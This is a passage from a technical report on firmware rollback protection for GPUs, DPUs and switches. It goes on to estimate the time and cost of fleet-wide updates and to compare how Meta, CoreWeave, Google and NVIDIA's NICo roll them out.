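The running firmware checks the list during an update, but NVIDIA doesn't describe the additional check at each startup that Kelly's specification calls for. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether a card keeps its list after an update replaces the image that contained it. Some cards have a security setting that still permits direct access to flash, which lets an administrator install firmware without the signature check.

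NVIDIA has also documented rollback protection in the release notes for MFT, the programs administrators use to manage these cards. The undated entry for release 4.17.0 in NVIDIA's *MFT Release Notes Change Log History* reports that NVIDIA enabled the protection to keep old vulnerable firmware off the device. It is unclear from this one-sentence entry whether the card or the tool refuses the old image. If only the tool does, the protection would not stop someone who installs firmware without it.

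NVIDIA does not support downgrading the ConnectX-8, one of its newer cards, to any firmware version earlier than 40.45.1020, according to its *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*. NVIDIA calls that version "the April release". The year is probably 2025, because NVIDIA's *Changes in This Release* links version 28.47.1026, for another card in the family, to October 2025. The limit is still in a later edition of the ConnectX-8 notes, which lists changes up to version 40.48.1000.

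Again NVIDIA gives no reason, and it doesn't say that the card will refuse an older image. The same release changed how the card moderates congestion messages by default, but operators can adjust that with a setting, so it is unlikely to be the reason for the limit. An earlier release, 40.44.1036, replaced the commands for reading diagnostic counters, and monitoring software that uses the old commands now gets only zeros. NVIDIA set no downgrade limit for that release, even though the change seriously broke compatibility. It is therefore plausible, though only a guess, that NVIDIA set the April limit for security reasons.

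### BlueField DPUs and switches

For BlueField-3 DPUs, NVIDIA's *Networking BlueField-3 Firmware Release Notes* list tested versions that customers "can upgrade from or downgrade to". For firmware 32.39.5124, part of a long-term support series, the list contains that version and two earlier ones, 32.39.5050 and 32.39.4082. All three belong to the same series, so the list doesn't help an operator who wants to return to an older series. A version missing from the list may be untested rather than blocked, and the list doesn't give a security floor.

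NVIDIA allows downgrades on its NVLink switches, which connect the GPUs in a rack. The switch keeps two copies of its operating system, NVOS, in separate partitions, and can start from one if the other becomes corrupted. In the March 2026 manual, NVIDIA tells administrators to save the configuration, install an older image in the unused partition with a "force" option, and check after a reboot that the older image is there.

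When the switch returns to older software, it uses a configuration file saved at the time of the upgrade, so every change made since then is lost. If the older version has never run on that switch, the configuration is empty, and the administrator has to restore it from the saved copy.

NVIDIA says the firmware for the switch chips is part of NVOS, so downgrading NVOS presumably downgrades that firmware too. The switch tray's BMC, BIOS and programmable logic have separate packages, which this procedure doesn't cover.

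NVIDIA gives almost identical instructions for its InfiniBand switches, which connect servers across a cluster. NVIDIA doesn't mention fuses or a minimum version in either procedure.

### AMD's GPUs

Whether AMD documents a rollback depends on the GPU model. A July 2026 user guide, AMD (2026), describes a rollback command in AMD's firmware tool for the Instinct MI50, MI100, MI210, MI250 and MI350. An operator can name the maintenance update to return to. If the operator doesn't name one, the tool returns to the first general release. On an MI250, which has had six maintenance updates, that could remove the fixes in all six, so an operator who wants to go back only one step has to name the version.

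AMD has a practical reason to allow downgrades. All the Instinct GPUs in one server must run identical firmware for the server to work properly, and AMD tells operators to update or roll back the GPUs after replacing one. If a replacement arrives with newer firmware than the others, the operator can roll it back to match. If a security floor blocked the rollback, the operator would have to update all the other GPUs instead.

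The management controller on the MI350X's multi-GPU board blocks at least some firmware downgrades. In its October 2025 release notes, AMD (2025) lists a fix for a case in which the controller blocked a downgrade of the whole firmware bundle but sent no Redfish event. AMD added a warning that the update had failed. Before the fix, an operator relying on those events could have thought the downgrade had worked. AMD doesn't explain which downgrades the controller blocks, or why.

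This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rollback command for the "MI350", because the tool's August 2026 maintenance release, AMD (2026), lists only the MI350P, a different model.

One component in the MI350X bundle has a field called "SecurityVersion", but its value is 0 in both the October 2025 release and the one before it. If this field is an SVN, it couldn't block a move between those two releases. The value was still 0 in the May 2026 notes for the MI350X and MI355X (AMD, 2026). The May 2026 release notes for the MI300X (AMD, 2026) don't mention downgrades, fuses or floors.

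### BMC and BIOS settings

NVIDIA allows BMC downgrades on the DGX B300 even when they bring back a vulnerability. Version 01.02.08 fixes a security flaw, CVE-2026-98432, and updates Redis, the database software that the BMC uses. Administrators can still go back to a version without the fix, but NVIDIA tells them to clear the database after every BMC downgrade because the formats are incompatible.

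NVIDIA similarly lists no downgrade limit for any BMC or BIOS version in its change list for the DGX H100 and H200, which runs to BMC 24.07.12. This includes BMC 23.09.20, even though that version included security improvements from an August 2023 bulletin.

Dell claims more protection but gives few details. Dell's *Firmware rollback protection*, part of an undated guide to its PowerEdge AI servers, says the feature prevents "unauthorized downgrades" to versions that may be vulnerable. The page doesn't explain who can authorize a downgrade, which components the feature covers, or whether it relies on fuses, a counter or a setting. As with NIST's guidelines, the word "unauthorized" may not rule out downgrades by an attacker with a stolen administrator password.

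A device may still reject older firmware when its settings permit downgrades. nobuto-m's *No, you can't downgrade T14 Gen 3 AMD's UEFI BIOS* describes a Lenovo laptop whose BIOS has an option to turn off rollback prevention. With the option off, the laptop still rejected the older BIOS because its AMD processor had a separate protection that only the manufacturer can control. This is one person's account of a laptop, so it can't show how servers behave, but a server could have the same two layers of protection.

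### Documented limits by device

"Not stated" in this table means that the document gives no mechanism. The device may still have one.

| Device | Mechanism | What the maker documents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs using Secure AI | Not stated | Unsupported: from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier | Undated |
| DGX H100/H200 | ForceUpdate option | Allowed, with no floor given | Undated |
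| DGX B200 retimers | "Design limitation" | Blocked: from bundle 26.07.1 to earlier bundles | July 2026 |
| ConnectX-4 and later | Forbidden-version list; minimum version | Blocked: versions on the list | Example from June 2018 |
| ConnectX-8 | Not stated | Unsupported: below 40.45.1020 | April, probably 2025 |
| BlueField-3, version 32.39.5124 | Not stated | Allowed: two earlier tested versions | Undated |
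| NVLink switches | Second NVOS partition | Allowed, but newer settings are lost | March 2026 |
| InfiniBand switches | Second NVOS partition | Allowed, but newer settings are lost | Undated |
| AMD MI50, MI100, MI210, MI250, MI350 | Rollback command | Allowed | July 2026 |
| AMD MI350X | Not stated | Blocked: some bundle downgrades | October 2025 |
| AMD MI300X | Not stated | Nothing | May 2026 |
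| DGX B300 BMC | Not stated | Allowed, but the database must be cleared | 2026 |
| Dell PowerEdge AI servers | Not stated | Blocked: "unauthorized" downgrades | Undated |

### Why the reason for a limit matters

NVIDIA explains what is incompatible about the B300's database and how to deal with it, but makers rarely say why an update can't be reversed. Several causes can look the same to an operator.

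On the DGX B200, updating the GPU firmware directly from a version before 97.00.5E to one after 97.00.7C may fail because the two versions use incompatible data structures. NVIDIA explains this in its list of known issues, and the solution is to install a version between them first. The error message reports that "verification" of the image failed, rates the problem as critical and offers no resolution, so an operator could easily suspect a bad signature or a security floor. The July 2026 archive for the B200 includes a "transition package" for the GPU tray, which may be meant for this problem, though NVIDIA doesn't explain its purpose there.

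Hardware changes can also prevent a downgrade. Makers sometimes change the flash chip on a card, and firmware written before the change may not support the new chip. Two cards of the same model could therefore differ in the oldest firmware they can run, even if no security rule blocks downgrades. NVIDIA added a clear error message for this case in MFT 4.18.0.

Changes to keys and certificates can also prevent downgrades. A ConnectX card accepts only images signed with a key that its running firmware recognizes, so a release that drops an old key would block images signed only with that key. AMD's MI350X notes show a signing key ID of 0 in October 2025 and 20 by May 2026. AMD doesn't say whether devices with the newer firmware still accept the older key.

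BlueField-3 has a related problem with its boot ROM, a small program on the card that the server's BIOS runs at start-up. Version 32.39.5124 is the last release signed under Microsoft's 2011 certificate, and NVIDIA planned to use only the 2023 certificate from February 2026. If a server's BIOS trusts only one of these certificates, Secure Boot will reject a boot ROM signed under the other. A downgraded card may then run the old firmware but fail to start the server over the network.

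These causes have different remedies. If the format changed, the operator can install an intermediate version or clear a database. If the problem is a certificate, the operator can update the BIOS's list of trusted certificates. If the cause is a security floor, the operator has to wait for a new release. An operator can try the downgrade on one node to see whether it accepts the old image, but can't tell why if the node refuses it. The result may also not apply to other nodes, which may have different chips or floors.

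A format change may stop an ordinary downgrade but not one by someone who knows the workaround. An operator who mistakes the format change for a security floor may wrongly conclude that nobody can reinstall a vulnerable version.

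## What an update costs, from vendor timings and training logs

A server can't do useful work while its firmware is changing, whether the operator is installing a new release or going back to an old one. For release 26.07.2 of its DGX H100 and H200 firmware, NVIDIA says the motherboard tray takes about 85 minutes if its parts update one after another, or 68 minutes 35 seconds if they update in parallel. The GPU tray takes another 11 minutes 11 seconds. These times are for a server moving up from the previous release, 26.03.2.

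### Where the time goes

The slowest parts to update are the motherboard tray's two programmable logic chips, which together take almost 32 minutes, nearly three times as long as the entire GPU tray. On the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA lists four such chips, which account for 74 of the 109 minutes.

| Part (minutes:seconds) | DGX H100/H200, release 26.07.2 | DGX B300, release 26.08.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic chips | 31:46 (two) | 73:53 (four) |
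| BMC | 24:44 | 24:12 |
| Six power supplies | 13:51 | No time given |
| BIOS | 8:00 | 8:55 |
| Two retimers | 4:04 | Not listed |
| Two PCIe switches | 1:17 | 1:01 |
| Two roots of trust | 1:08 | 1:04 |
| **Motherboard tray, in sequence** | 84:50 | 109:05 |
| **Motherboard tray, in parallel** | 68:35 | 34:43 |
| **GPU tray, in parallel** | 11:11 | 10:48 |

Parallel updating helps the B300 far more than the H100. The B300's parallel total is only about four minutes longer than its slowest single part, so nearly everything must be running at once. The H100's parallel total is 44 minutes longer than its slowest part, which suggests that much of the work still happens in sequence. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, the December 2025 release notes for the same machines, gives an H100 parallel time of 35 minutes 25 seconds, though each part took almost as long as it does now. NVIDIA doesn't explain why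 the parallel time has since nearly doubled.

NVIDIA also probably measured these update times once and copied them into later guides. Its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* gives each motherboard part the same duration as the July guide does, to the second, even though the BMC and BIOS images are different. The July guide for the DGX B200, a different machine, repeats those durations. The published times are good enough for planning a maintenance window, but an operator who needs an accurate figure should time updates on a few of its own servers.

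The July table leaves the duration blank for the Ethernet adapters, the drives and the TPM, although one of the Samsung drives has new firmware in that release. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether the times it lists include the resets and power cycles needed to activate the new firmware.

### Most releases change only a few parts

The 85-minute total covers rewriting every timed part on the motherboard tray, including parts whose firmware hasn't changed. Comparing the version lists of successive releases shows that only two of these parts, the BMC and the BIOS, had new versions in July 2026. Updating those two takes 32 minutes 44 seconds. The GPU tray package is the same file as in March.

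| Release | Timed parts with new firmware | Time for those parts | Time for all timed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.10.1 | GPU tray | 12:30 | 12:30 |
| 25.12.2 | BMC, BIOS, power supplies | 47:58 | 97:23 |
| 26.03.2 | BMC, GPU tray | 36:44 | 97:00 |
| 26.07.2 | BMC, BIOS | 32:44 | 96:11 |

The last two columns assume that motherboard parts update in sequence. For the first release, NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* gives a time only for the GPU tray. Rewriting everything would take about five hours per server over the four releases. If the update software skipped parts already at the right version, the total would be about two hours and ten minutes.

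### A rack of 72 GPUs

Update time is harder to estimate for the GB200 NVL72 rack. For one of the rack's NVLink switch trays, NVIDIA estimates 12 minutes for the BMC, 10 for the programmable logic, 10 for the NVOS operating system, 4 for the BIOS, 2 for the FPGA and 15 seconds for each of two root-of-trust images. Run in sequence, these updates take 38.5 minutes plus a final power cycle, though not every release includes all of them. The total also excludes the compute trays, which hold the GPUs.

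The bigger difference from a DGX is that an operator has to plan for 72 GPUs stopping at a time instead of eight. The 72 GPUs share their switches, and according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade*, these systems need a coordinated upgrade of all the compute and NVLink shelves.

If a rack's nine switch trays all update at once, the rack loses 38.5 minutes, or 46 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU out of use for an hour). Updating them one after another would take almost six hours and lose 416 GPU-hours. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* describes a tool that can update separate trays at the same time, from version 2.0.5 onwards. It can't update the BMC and the compute tray together, because the BMC doesn't have enough memory.

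### An example with 2,000 servers

Suppose an operator has 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server is out of service for two hours. NVIDIA's July times account for 80 of those 120 minutes, with the motherboard tray updating in parallel and the GPU tray after it. The other 40 minutes are an assumed allowance for draining, restarting and testing. The whole update then takes up 2,000 × 8 × 2 = 32,000 GPU-hours.

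This total is the same however many servers the operator takes out together, but the length of the rollout is not:

- With 100 servers out at once, the fleet loses 5% of its capacity and needs 20 rounds, which take 40 hours.
- With five out at once, it loses only 0.25% but needs 400 rounds. At two hours each, working day and night, that is about 33 days.

The release schedule limits the slow option. Judging by their version numbers, DGX H100 releases came out in October and December 2025 and in March and July 2026, two, three and four months apart. A 33-day rollout would take up more than half of the shortest interval, and the fleet would run a mix of old and new firmware throughout.

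An operator who updated five B300 servers at a time and took every release might never finish, because a new release could come out before the last was fully installed. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* includes a motherboard package whose number appears to be a date, 5 June 2026, so the "05" in the version is not a reliable release month. The equivalent package in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* appears to date from 6 July, 31 days later.

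The two-hour figure could be too high or too low. If the operator's software skips unchanged parts, the July update takes about 73 minutes per server, including the same 40-minute allowance, and the total falls to roughly 19,500 GPU-hours. Draining could easily raise the total. If four of a server's GPUs sit idle for six hours while jobs on the other four finish, the server loses 24 GPU-hours, more than the 16 lost during the two-hour update. If failed updates left one server in a hundred needing a day of repairs, the fleet would lose another 3,840 GPU-hours.

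Even so, firmware updates would directly use a little under 0.1% of the fleet's capacity. At two hours per GPU and one release every three months, they would take 128,000 GPU-hours a year, out of the about 140 million that the fleet's 16,000 GPUs can supply.

### What the lost time is worth

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the 32,000 GPU-hours for one update are worth $94,400, and four updates a year cost about $378,000. The H200 uses the same firmware release but rented for $6.88 an hour, so one update costs about $220,000. The H200 price had risen 14.7% in a week, so that figure may soon be out of date.

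Other measures of the H100 price give a similar result. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. Its undated reading is $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At these prices, one update costs between about $88,000 and $113,000.

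AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a 72-GPU GB200 rack at $761.90 an hour, before a price revision due in October 2026. At that rate, two hours of maintenance would cost about $1,520 in lost rent.

An owner loses this money only if someone would have used the GPUs, so updating a server that would have been idle overnight costs almost nothing. Updating a server in the middle of a large training job can cost far more than that server's rent, because removing it may stop thousands of other GPUs.

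### What training logs record

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a training job on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of those stops, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. The planned stops included automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and changes that operators made to the job's configuration or data. Firmware upgrades therefore caused at most about a tenth of all stops, and probably fewer. The job still spent more than 90% of its time training.

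*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 job's rate was about 4.2, assuming eight GPUs per server, so Meta had since cut the rate nearly in half.

Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, 42 (6.2%) were for host maintenance. The reported rate implies a period of about ten weeks, or one maintenance stop roughly every 40 hours. The number that involved firmware is unknown. The interruptions are classified as "unexpected", which is odd for maintenance, so these may have been urgent repairs or the label may be loose. Another 38 stops are attributed to "system reboot", and some of those could also have been firmware activations.

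Neither log would record an update that Meta installed between jobs or on a spare server. A low count of maintenance stops might mean that updates cause little disruption, or that Meta delays them until they won't interrupt anything.

A fatal bug in drive firmware also stopped Meta's job. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of drive failures to the bug, which put drives into a read-only state with critical errors. Meta's automation found the affected servers and removed them. The number of stops the bug caused is unclear, because the paper discusses it under failures of PCIe devices (122 stops), alongside GPU faults, while drives have a separate entry with 30. But the bug could have caused more interruptions than all of Meta's host maintenance. An operator who postpones an update to avoid a restart risks interruptions from bugs like this one.

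### Why one server can stop them all

In ordinary large-scale training, the GPUs work in lockstep. Each processes its share of the data and calculates how the model should change, and none can begin the next step until they have all combined their results. If one server drops out, the others are left waiting for its results. The communication software usually can't continue without the missing server, so every GPU has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

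Salpekar and colleagues break the restart into stages:

1. **Finding a replacement.** This can take up to five minutes if the job gives back all its GPUs and asks for a new set. Keeping a few spare servers ready makes it much shorter.
2. **Reconnecting the GPUs.** This takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.
3. **Loading the software and checkpoint.** The time for this doesn't grow much with the size of the job.
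4. **Running the first step.** It can take several minutes, against about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to prepare data and compile code.

The whole process takes up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. An eight-GPU server that is out of service for two hours loses 16 GPU-hours. If removing it also stops 98,000 GPUs for ten minutes, the job loses about 16,000 more GPU-hours.

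Updating the 2,000 servers in the example takes up more GPU-hours if one job is using almost the whole fleet, because each round of updates can stop the entire job. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs lost 3% to 5% of its time to recovery, which works out at five to eight minutes per stop. Suppose each round stops the smaller fleet's job for five minutes while spare servers take over. The job then loses 1,333 GPU-hours per stop. Twenty rounds add about 27,000 GPU-hours to the original 32,000, while 400 rounds add 533,000, worth almost $1.6 million at the November H100 price. Updating a few servers at a time is the cautious choice for a fleet with many small jobs, but a very bad one for a fleet running a single large job.

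An operator can avoid most of that by swapping servers when the job has already stopped for another reason. At Meta's rate, a job on 2,000 servers would stop between four and five times a day. Replacing five servers at each stop would replace all 2,000 in about 87 days, close to the average interval between DGX H100 releases.

The operator can save a checkpoint immediately before a planned stop. But after a failure, the job also has to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint, and the ten minutes don't include that.

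### Training that continues without a failed server

Salpekar and colleagues designed a method to keep one failure from halting a whole training job. It divides the servers into groups called replicas, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. If a server fails, only its replica goes offline, and the rest continue. When the replica is ready to return, it copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica. In the step when it rejoins, it contributes zero to the exchange of results, so it finishes with the same model as the others without having done any of that step's training.

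They tried this on 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, by deliberately killing one replica. They report that the time for which the whole job stands still fell from ten minutes to three, and that the share of time spent training would rise from 44% to 80%. (Their printed formula for the 80% contains a fraction of 11/18. It should be 11/12, for eleven working replicas out of twelve, and that does give 80%.)

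The three-minute figure looks optimistic for the test itself. Detecting and handling the failure took about three minutes, and the replica's return delayed the others by roughly another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the delay to two faults, and the three-minute total seems to assume that their fixes work. They had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the measured delays, the job would spend about 72% of its time training, which is still a large improvement.

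The size of the gain also depends on how often servers fail. Both percentages assume a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At the rate Meta saw on 32,000 GPUs, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Ordinary training would then already reach 80%, and the new method about 93%.

The effect on the model was harder to check at full size. In tests on 256 GPUs, losing and restoring replicas caused some fluctuation during training but no significant loss of quality by the end.

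Ordinary recovery from a single failed server loses about 16,400 GPU-hours. If the job instead stalls for three minutes and then runs without one replica for seven more, the loss is about 5,900 GPU-hours. Planned maintenance could benefit as well, although Salpekar and colleagues tested only failures. An operator could take out all 1,024 of one replica's servers at once and update them while the other eleven replicas kept training. The job would be missing a twelfth of its GPUs for two hours, and it would stall once for all 1,024 servers.

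## How operators roll out updates, by their own accounts

Few companies have publicly explained how they update a large GPU fleet. Meta has given the most detail. It takes small groups of servers out of service one after another, applies all pending updates to each group, and starts again once it has gone through every server. In a June 2024 article about its AI training clusters, Meta calls this process a maintenance train and the share of capacity that goes out of service together a maintenance domain.

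### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta promises the teams that use its servers that all but one maintenance domain will be available at all times, and that every server will get its updates within a set time. It doesn't publish that time or the size of a domain.

In 2024 Meta's training clusters had about 50 components to update and more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation. A smaller operator can often shut down a whole cluster and update everything at once, which leaves all the servers identical. Meta considers this too risky and impractical at its size. Instead, it makes sure different component versions work together and rolls out each update gradually. Several rollouts are under way at any moment, and a slow one can take more than one maintenance cycle.

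Two servers in the same cluster can therefore run different firmware for a while, but Meta keeps the software inside each training job uniform, including CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Restarting a job's software is quick, whereas the layers below it can take hours to install or need a reboot. Job software sometimes depends on those lower layers, though, because a new CUDA version may need a newer driver on every server first.

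A program called OpsPlanner coordinates all this, and in 2024 it handled a million operations a day. For one group of servers, the process is roughly this:

1. OpsPlanner makes sure that the capacity reserved for maintenance can cover the group.
2. It takes the servers out of production.
3. It puts overlapping operations in order, so that they don't interfere with one another.
4. Once the updates are in place, it checks that each server has the ones it needs.
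5. It returns the servers to production.

Meta keeps one reserve of capacity for maintenance and another for failures, and the trains stop automatically if either runs out. A bad update that disabled servers would use up the failure reserve and halt its own rollout. An unrelated power fault could also halt the trains, delaying security fixes. The automatic stop wouldn't catch an update that only slowed servers, because a slow server still counts as available. Meta regards slow servers as extremely damaging because the rest of a job has to wait for them, and it runs three kinds of verification task to find such problems.

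Meta also removes failing updates from the trains automatically and tests changes in phases before they reach the whole fleet. It can run an emergency train for an urgent fix.

### What Meta's later papers add

The 2024 article says little about how well the trains work, beyond calling the gradual approach very successful "by and large". Meta's engineers have since published more about the difficulties. *PIMS*, by Marnat, Novikov and colleagues, describes a maintenance system that has run for five years and covers millions of servers. The paper calls the size of the capacity reserve the key challenge.

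*Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta updates ordinary servers, which run services such as search and video, in rotation. Each rack is a group. While one group updates, a second does the first group's work, and a third takes over jobs from servers that fail. The groups then swap roles.

Meta wants at least 95% of updates to finish within a fixed window. Its scheduler allowed for the worst-case duration of each update, so it used only 20% to 40% of the available time. A GPU operator could easily waste time in the same way by always allowing enough to rewrite every part, when most releases change only a few.

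Ding and colleagues replaced the worst-case figures with durations predicted by a model trained on more than four million past upgrades. They designed the model to overestimate slightly, because an update that overruns does more harm than one that finishes early. They also tried leaving the longest 1% or 0.1% of upgrades out of the training data, since a few extreme cases can inflate every estimate.

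In a test on firmware updates, which usually take one to two hours, a new scheduling method raised the number completed by 41%, from 3,536 to 4,989. The old method was cautious but still missed its target, completing only 91% of the updates it scheduled, compared with 96% under the new one. The gain might be smaller for GPU servers, because an operator can move a search service to another rack much more easily than one part of a training job.

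*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes an exception to the promise to reach every server. At Meta, several servers on a sled shared a network card, and the normal maintenance system had to drain all of them before it could update the card. If one was in repair, the whole sled missed the update. If 2% of servers were in repair and each sled held four, for example, about 8% of sleds would be blocked at any given moment. Meta was left with what the paper calls a "persistent tail" of servers that the trains couldn't reach.

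Meta's engineers responded with a second scheduler, which runs upgrade campaigns aimed at particular servers instead of waiting for the next train. Before each upgrade, it checks for conflicting maintenance and makes sure the region has enough capacity. It uses the same code as the trains to install and activate firmware, so the company doesn't have to maintain a second, less tested method.

The 2024 article is probably accurate about the method, since the later papers describe much the same one, but its guarantee that every server gets a visit was too optimistic, at least for this card. A company presenting its infrastructure to the public has no reason to mention such faults, unlike engineers explaining why they built something new.

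### Replacing servers or pausing them all

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, used a different method to update its H100 and H200 servers in January 2025. It told customers that it would install the new firmware outside their clusters and that updated servers would appear from 13 January. The update included NVIDIA's HGX bundle 1.5.0 and new firmware for the ConnectX-7 network cards. Customers didn't have to do anything, and CoreWeave expected no interruptions.

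CoreWeave doesn't describe how it swaps the servers. Presumably it updates a pool of spares, adds them to a customer's cluster, removes servers that haven't been updated as they become free, and updates those in turn. With 20 spares for every 1,000 servers, that would take 50 rounds. The burden shifts from the customer to CoreWeave, which has to keep the spares. The cluster also contains both versions until the last old server is removed, and a long training job could delay that for weeks. CoreWeave gave a start date but no end date, and its notice describes only what it expected to happen, not whether any jobs stopped.

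Google lets some customers choose when their GPU servers stop for maintenance. Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* recommends a single pause for training. The customer saves a checkpoint, stops the job, starts maintenance on all the servers together, and restarts the job a few hours later. For inference, where a model answers users' requests, Google recommends maintaining the servers in batches so that most of them stay available.

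Google also gives a formula for the smallest batch size that will finish the rollout before a deadline. It allows four hours per batch, so the customer divides the remaining hours by four, rounds down, and divides the number of servers by the result. With 600 servers and 50 hours left, the customer can run 12 batches of 50. A customer who waits until ten hours remain has time for two batches and must take half of the service offline at once.

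These are instructions for customers, so they don't show how Google tests firmware or decides which version to install. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) argue that large cloud companies market their capacity as uniform while the hardware differs and some of its underlying states are "invisible" to the customer. Hoffman and Smith are NVIDIA engineers who draw on two years of running GPU fleets in several regions. The summary of their talk gives no measurements, and NVIDIA has its own cloud service to promote. Still, a customer who can't see the firmware versions can't check a provider's claim that an update is complete.

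### How many servers to take out at once

Meta chooses the size of a maintenance domain by balancing the amount of capacity made unavailable, which grows with the domain, against job interruptions, which are more frequent with smaller domains. Meta hasn't published a formula, but a simple model illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose an operator always keeps a fraction *d* of its fleet out of production and gets through the whole fleet in a time *T*. It needs 1/*d* batches. A single job uses the rest of the fleet, and it loses a time *r* whenever a new batch goes out. Over a full cycle the job loses *r*/*d*, which is a fraction *r*/(*dT*) of its time. The total loss is approximately:

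*L* = *d* + *r*/(*dT*)

The first term grows with the size of the domain and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

*d* = √(*r*/*T*)

Suppose *r* is ten minutes, about how long Meta's largest jobs need to restart, and *T* is 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The best domain size is then about 1.5% of the fleet, which means about 66 stops per cycle.

| Fleet out at once | Stops in 30 days | Capacity lost to the reserve | Time lost to restarts | Total loss |
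|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 400 | 0.25% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 1.5% | 66 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

The exact domain size has a modest effect on the total loss. Doubling it from 1.5% to 3% raises the loss from 3.0% to 3.8%. The best size is smaller when restarts are faster or jobs are smaller. If every job uses a tenth of the fleet and each batch comes from only one job, the best size falls to about 0.5%.

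The model depends heavily on the assumption that the reserved capacity does no useful work. With 66 batches in 30 days, each batch has almost 11 hours, but the update itself might take only two. If the operator could put the servers back to work immediately, the updates would use 0.3% of the fleet's time whatever the batch size, and only the time lost to restarts would vary. The plan that loses the least time would then be to stop everything once, as Google recommends for training. A two-hour pause and a ten-minute restart every 30 days would take up about 0.3% of the fleet's time, a tenth of the 3% in the table.

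A company with one big training job has a good reason to pause the whole fleet for an update, provided it has tried the update on a few servers first. Meta can't pause its whole fleet, because some of its jobs must run at all hours. Updating every server during one pause also exposes them all to a faulty update at the same time.

### NVIDIA's controller, step by step

NVIDIA's Infrastructure Controller (NICo) is open-source software that automates setting up, updating and cleaning servers. According to NVIDIA's *NICo*, it is for NVIDIA's cloud partners and other operators of large AI sites. Its documentation describes an update process in far more detail than Meta or CoreWeave does, but it covers what the software can do, not how any particular operator has set it up.

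By default, a scheduler looks for work every five minutes. Based on NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, the sequence for a server is:

1. **Compare.** NICo reads the installed versions through Redfish and compares them with the firmware baseline, the set of versions that the operator has approved for that hardware model.
2. **Check health.** The server must be in a state that allows an update and not already in maintenance. Some firmware also requires the operator to have opened an update window.
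3. **Check the caps.** NICo counts the servers that are already out of service and calculates how many more can join them.
4. **Drain.** It marks the server as updating, which prevents anyone from assigning it to a customer.
5. **Flash.** It uploads the firmware and follows the installation, or runs a script that the operator has approved.
6. **Activate.** It resets the BMC or the whole server, depending on the hardware.
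7. **Verify.** It reads the versions again.
8. **Return.** It clears the mark, and the server becomes available. If the update failed, NICo waits an hour by default and then tries again where it can.

The draining step is easier than at Meta because NICo normally waits for the customer to leave. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* says that BIOS and BMC updates happen on healthy, unoccupied servers. A customer who keeps a server for a year could therefore run old firmware the whole time. However, NICo has a setting for the hours when servers may reboot automatically, and its name, `instance_autoreboot_period`, suggests that it applies to servers customers are using.

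NVIDIA's sample configuration limits updates to five servers at a time or 10% of the site, whichever is lower. At a site with 200 servers, the limit is five, so if two are already in maintenance, NICo can start three more. The sample also sets a four-hour window for updates. If the operator opened a window every night and each update took two hours, NICo could update ten servers a night and finish the site in 20 nights.

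The default settings are more cautious. Automatic server firmware updates are off, and even after an operator turns them on, someone has to tag servers by hand before NICo updates them. The operator can also turn on automatic updates for only certain models or machines, which makes it easy to create a test group.

NICo has a less cautious default, with no cap on the number of servers updating together until the operator sets one. The remaining limit is 16 simultaneous flashing operations, which is 8% of the servers at a 200-server site but half of those at a 32-server site.

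Leaving automatic updates off can also cause version drift. NICo brings a new server up to the baseline before making it available, and quarantines it if that fails. Servers already in use keep their current firmware unless someone acts, so an operator who raises the baseline and forgets the tags will have older firmware on those servers than on new ones.

NICo handles DPUs differently. By default, it updates a DPU automatically if the firmware of its network-card part isn't on an approved list. To do this, NICo reinstalls the DPU's operating system and configures the DPU again, as NVIDIA's *DPU Lifecycle Management* explains. Only the network-card firmware triggers this process, so if that firmware is approved but the DPU's own BMC is out of date, the BMC presumably isn't updated until something else causes a reinstallation.

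Certain GB200 updates still require manual work. NICo puts the server in a waiting state while staff follow NVIDIA's service procedure, and resumes its checks once they report that they have finished. In version 2.1, NVIDIA added phased rack-level rollouts, which let an operator limit each phase to a share of the site's racks.

### Raising a security floor across a fleet

Batches and caps limit how many servers a faulty update can reach. They don't help an operator go back, and a higher security floor can make that impossible. Meta's article, CoreWeave's notice and NVIDIA's update instructions for NICo don't mention security floors. The published designs for rollback protection point to the following order when the operator can choose when to raise the floor:

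1. Update a small test group that includes every hardware configuration in the fleet.
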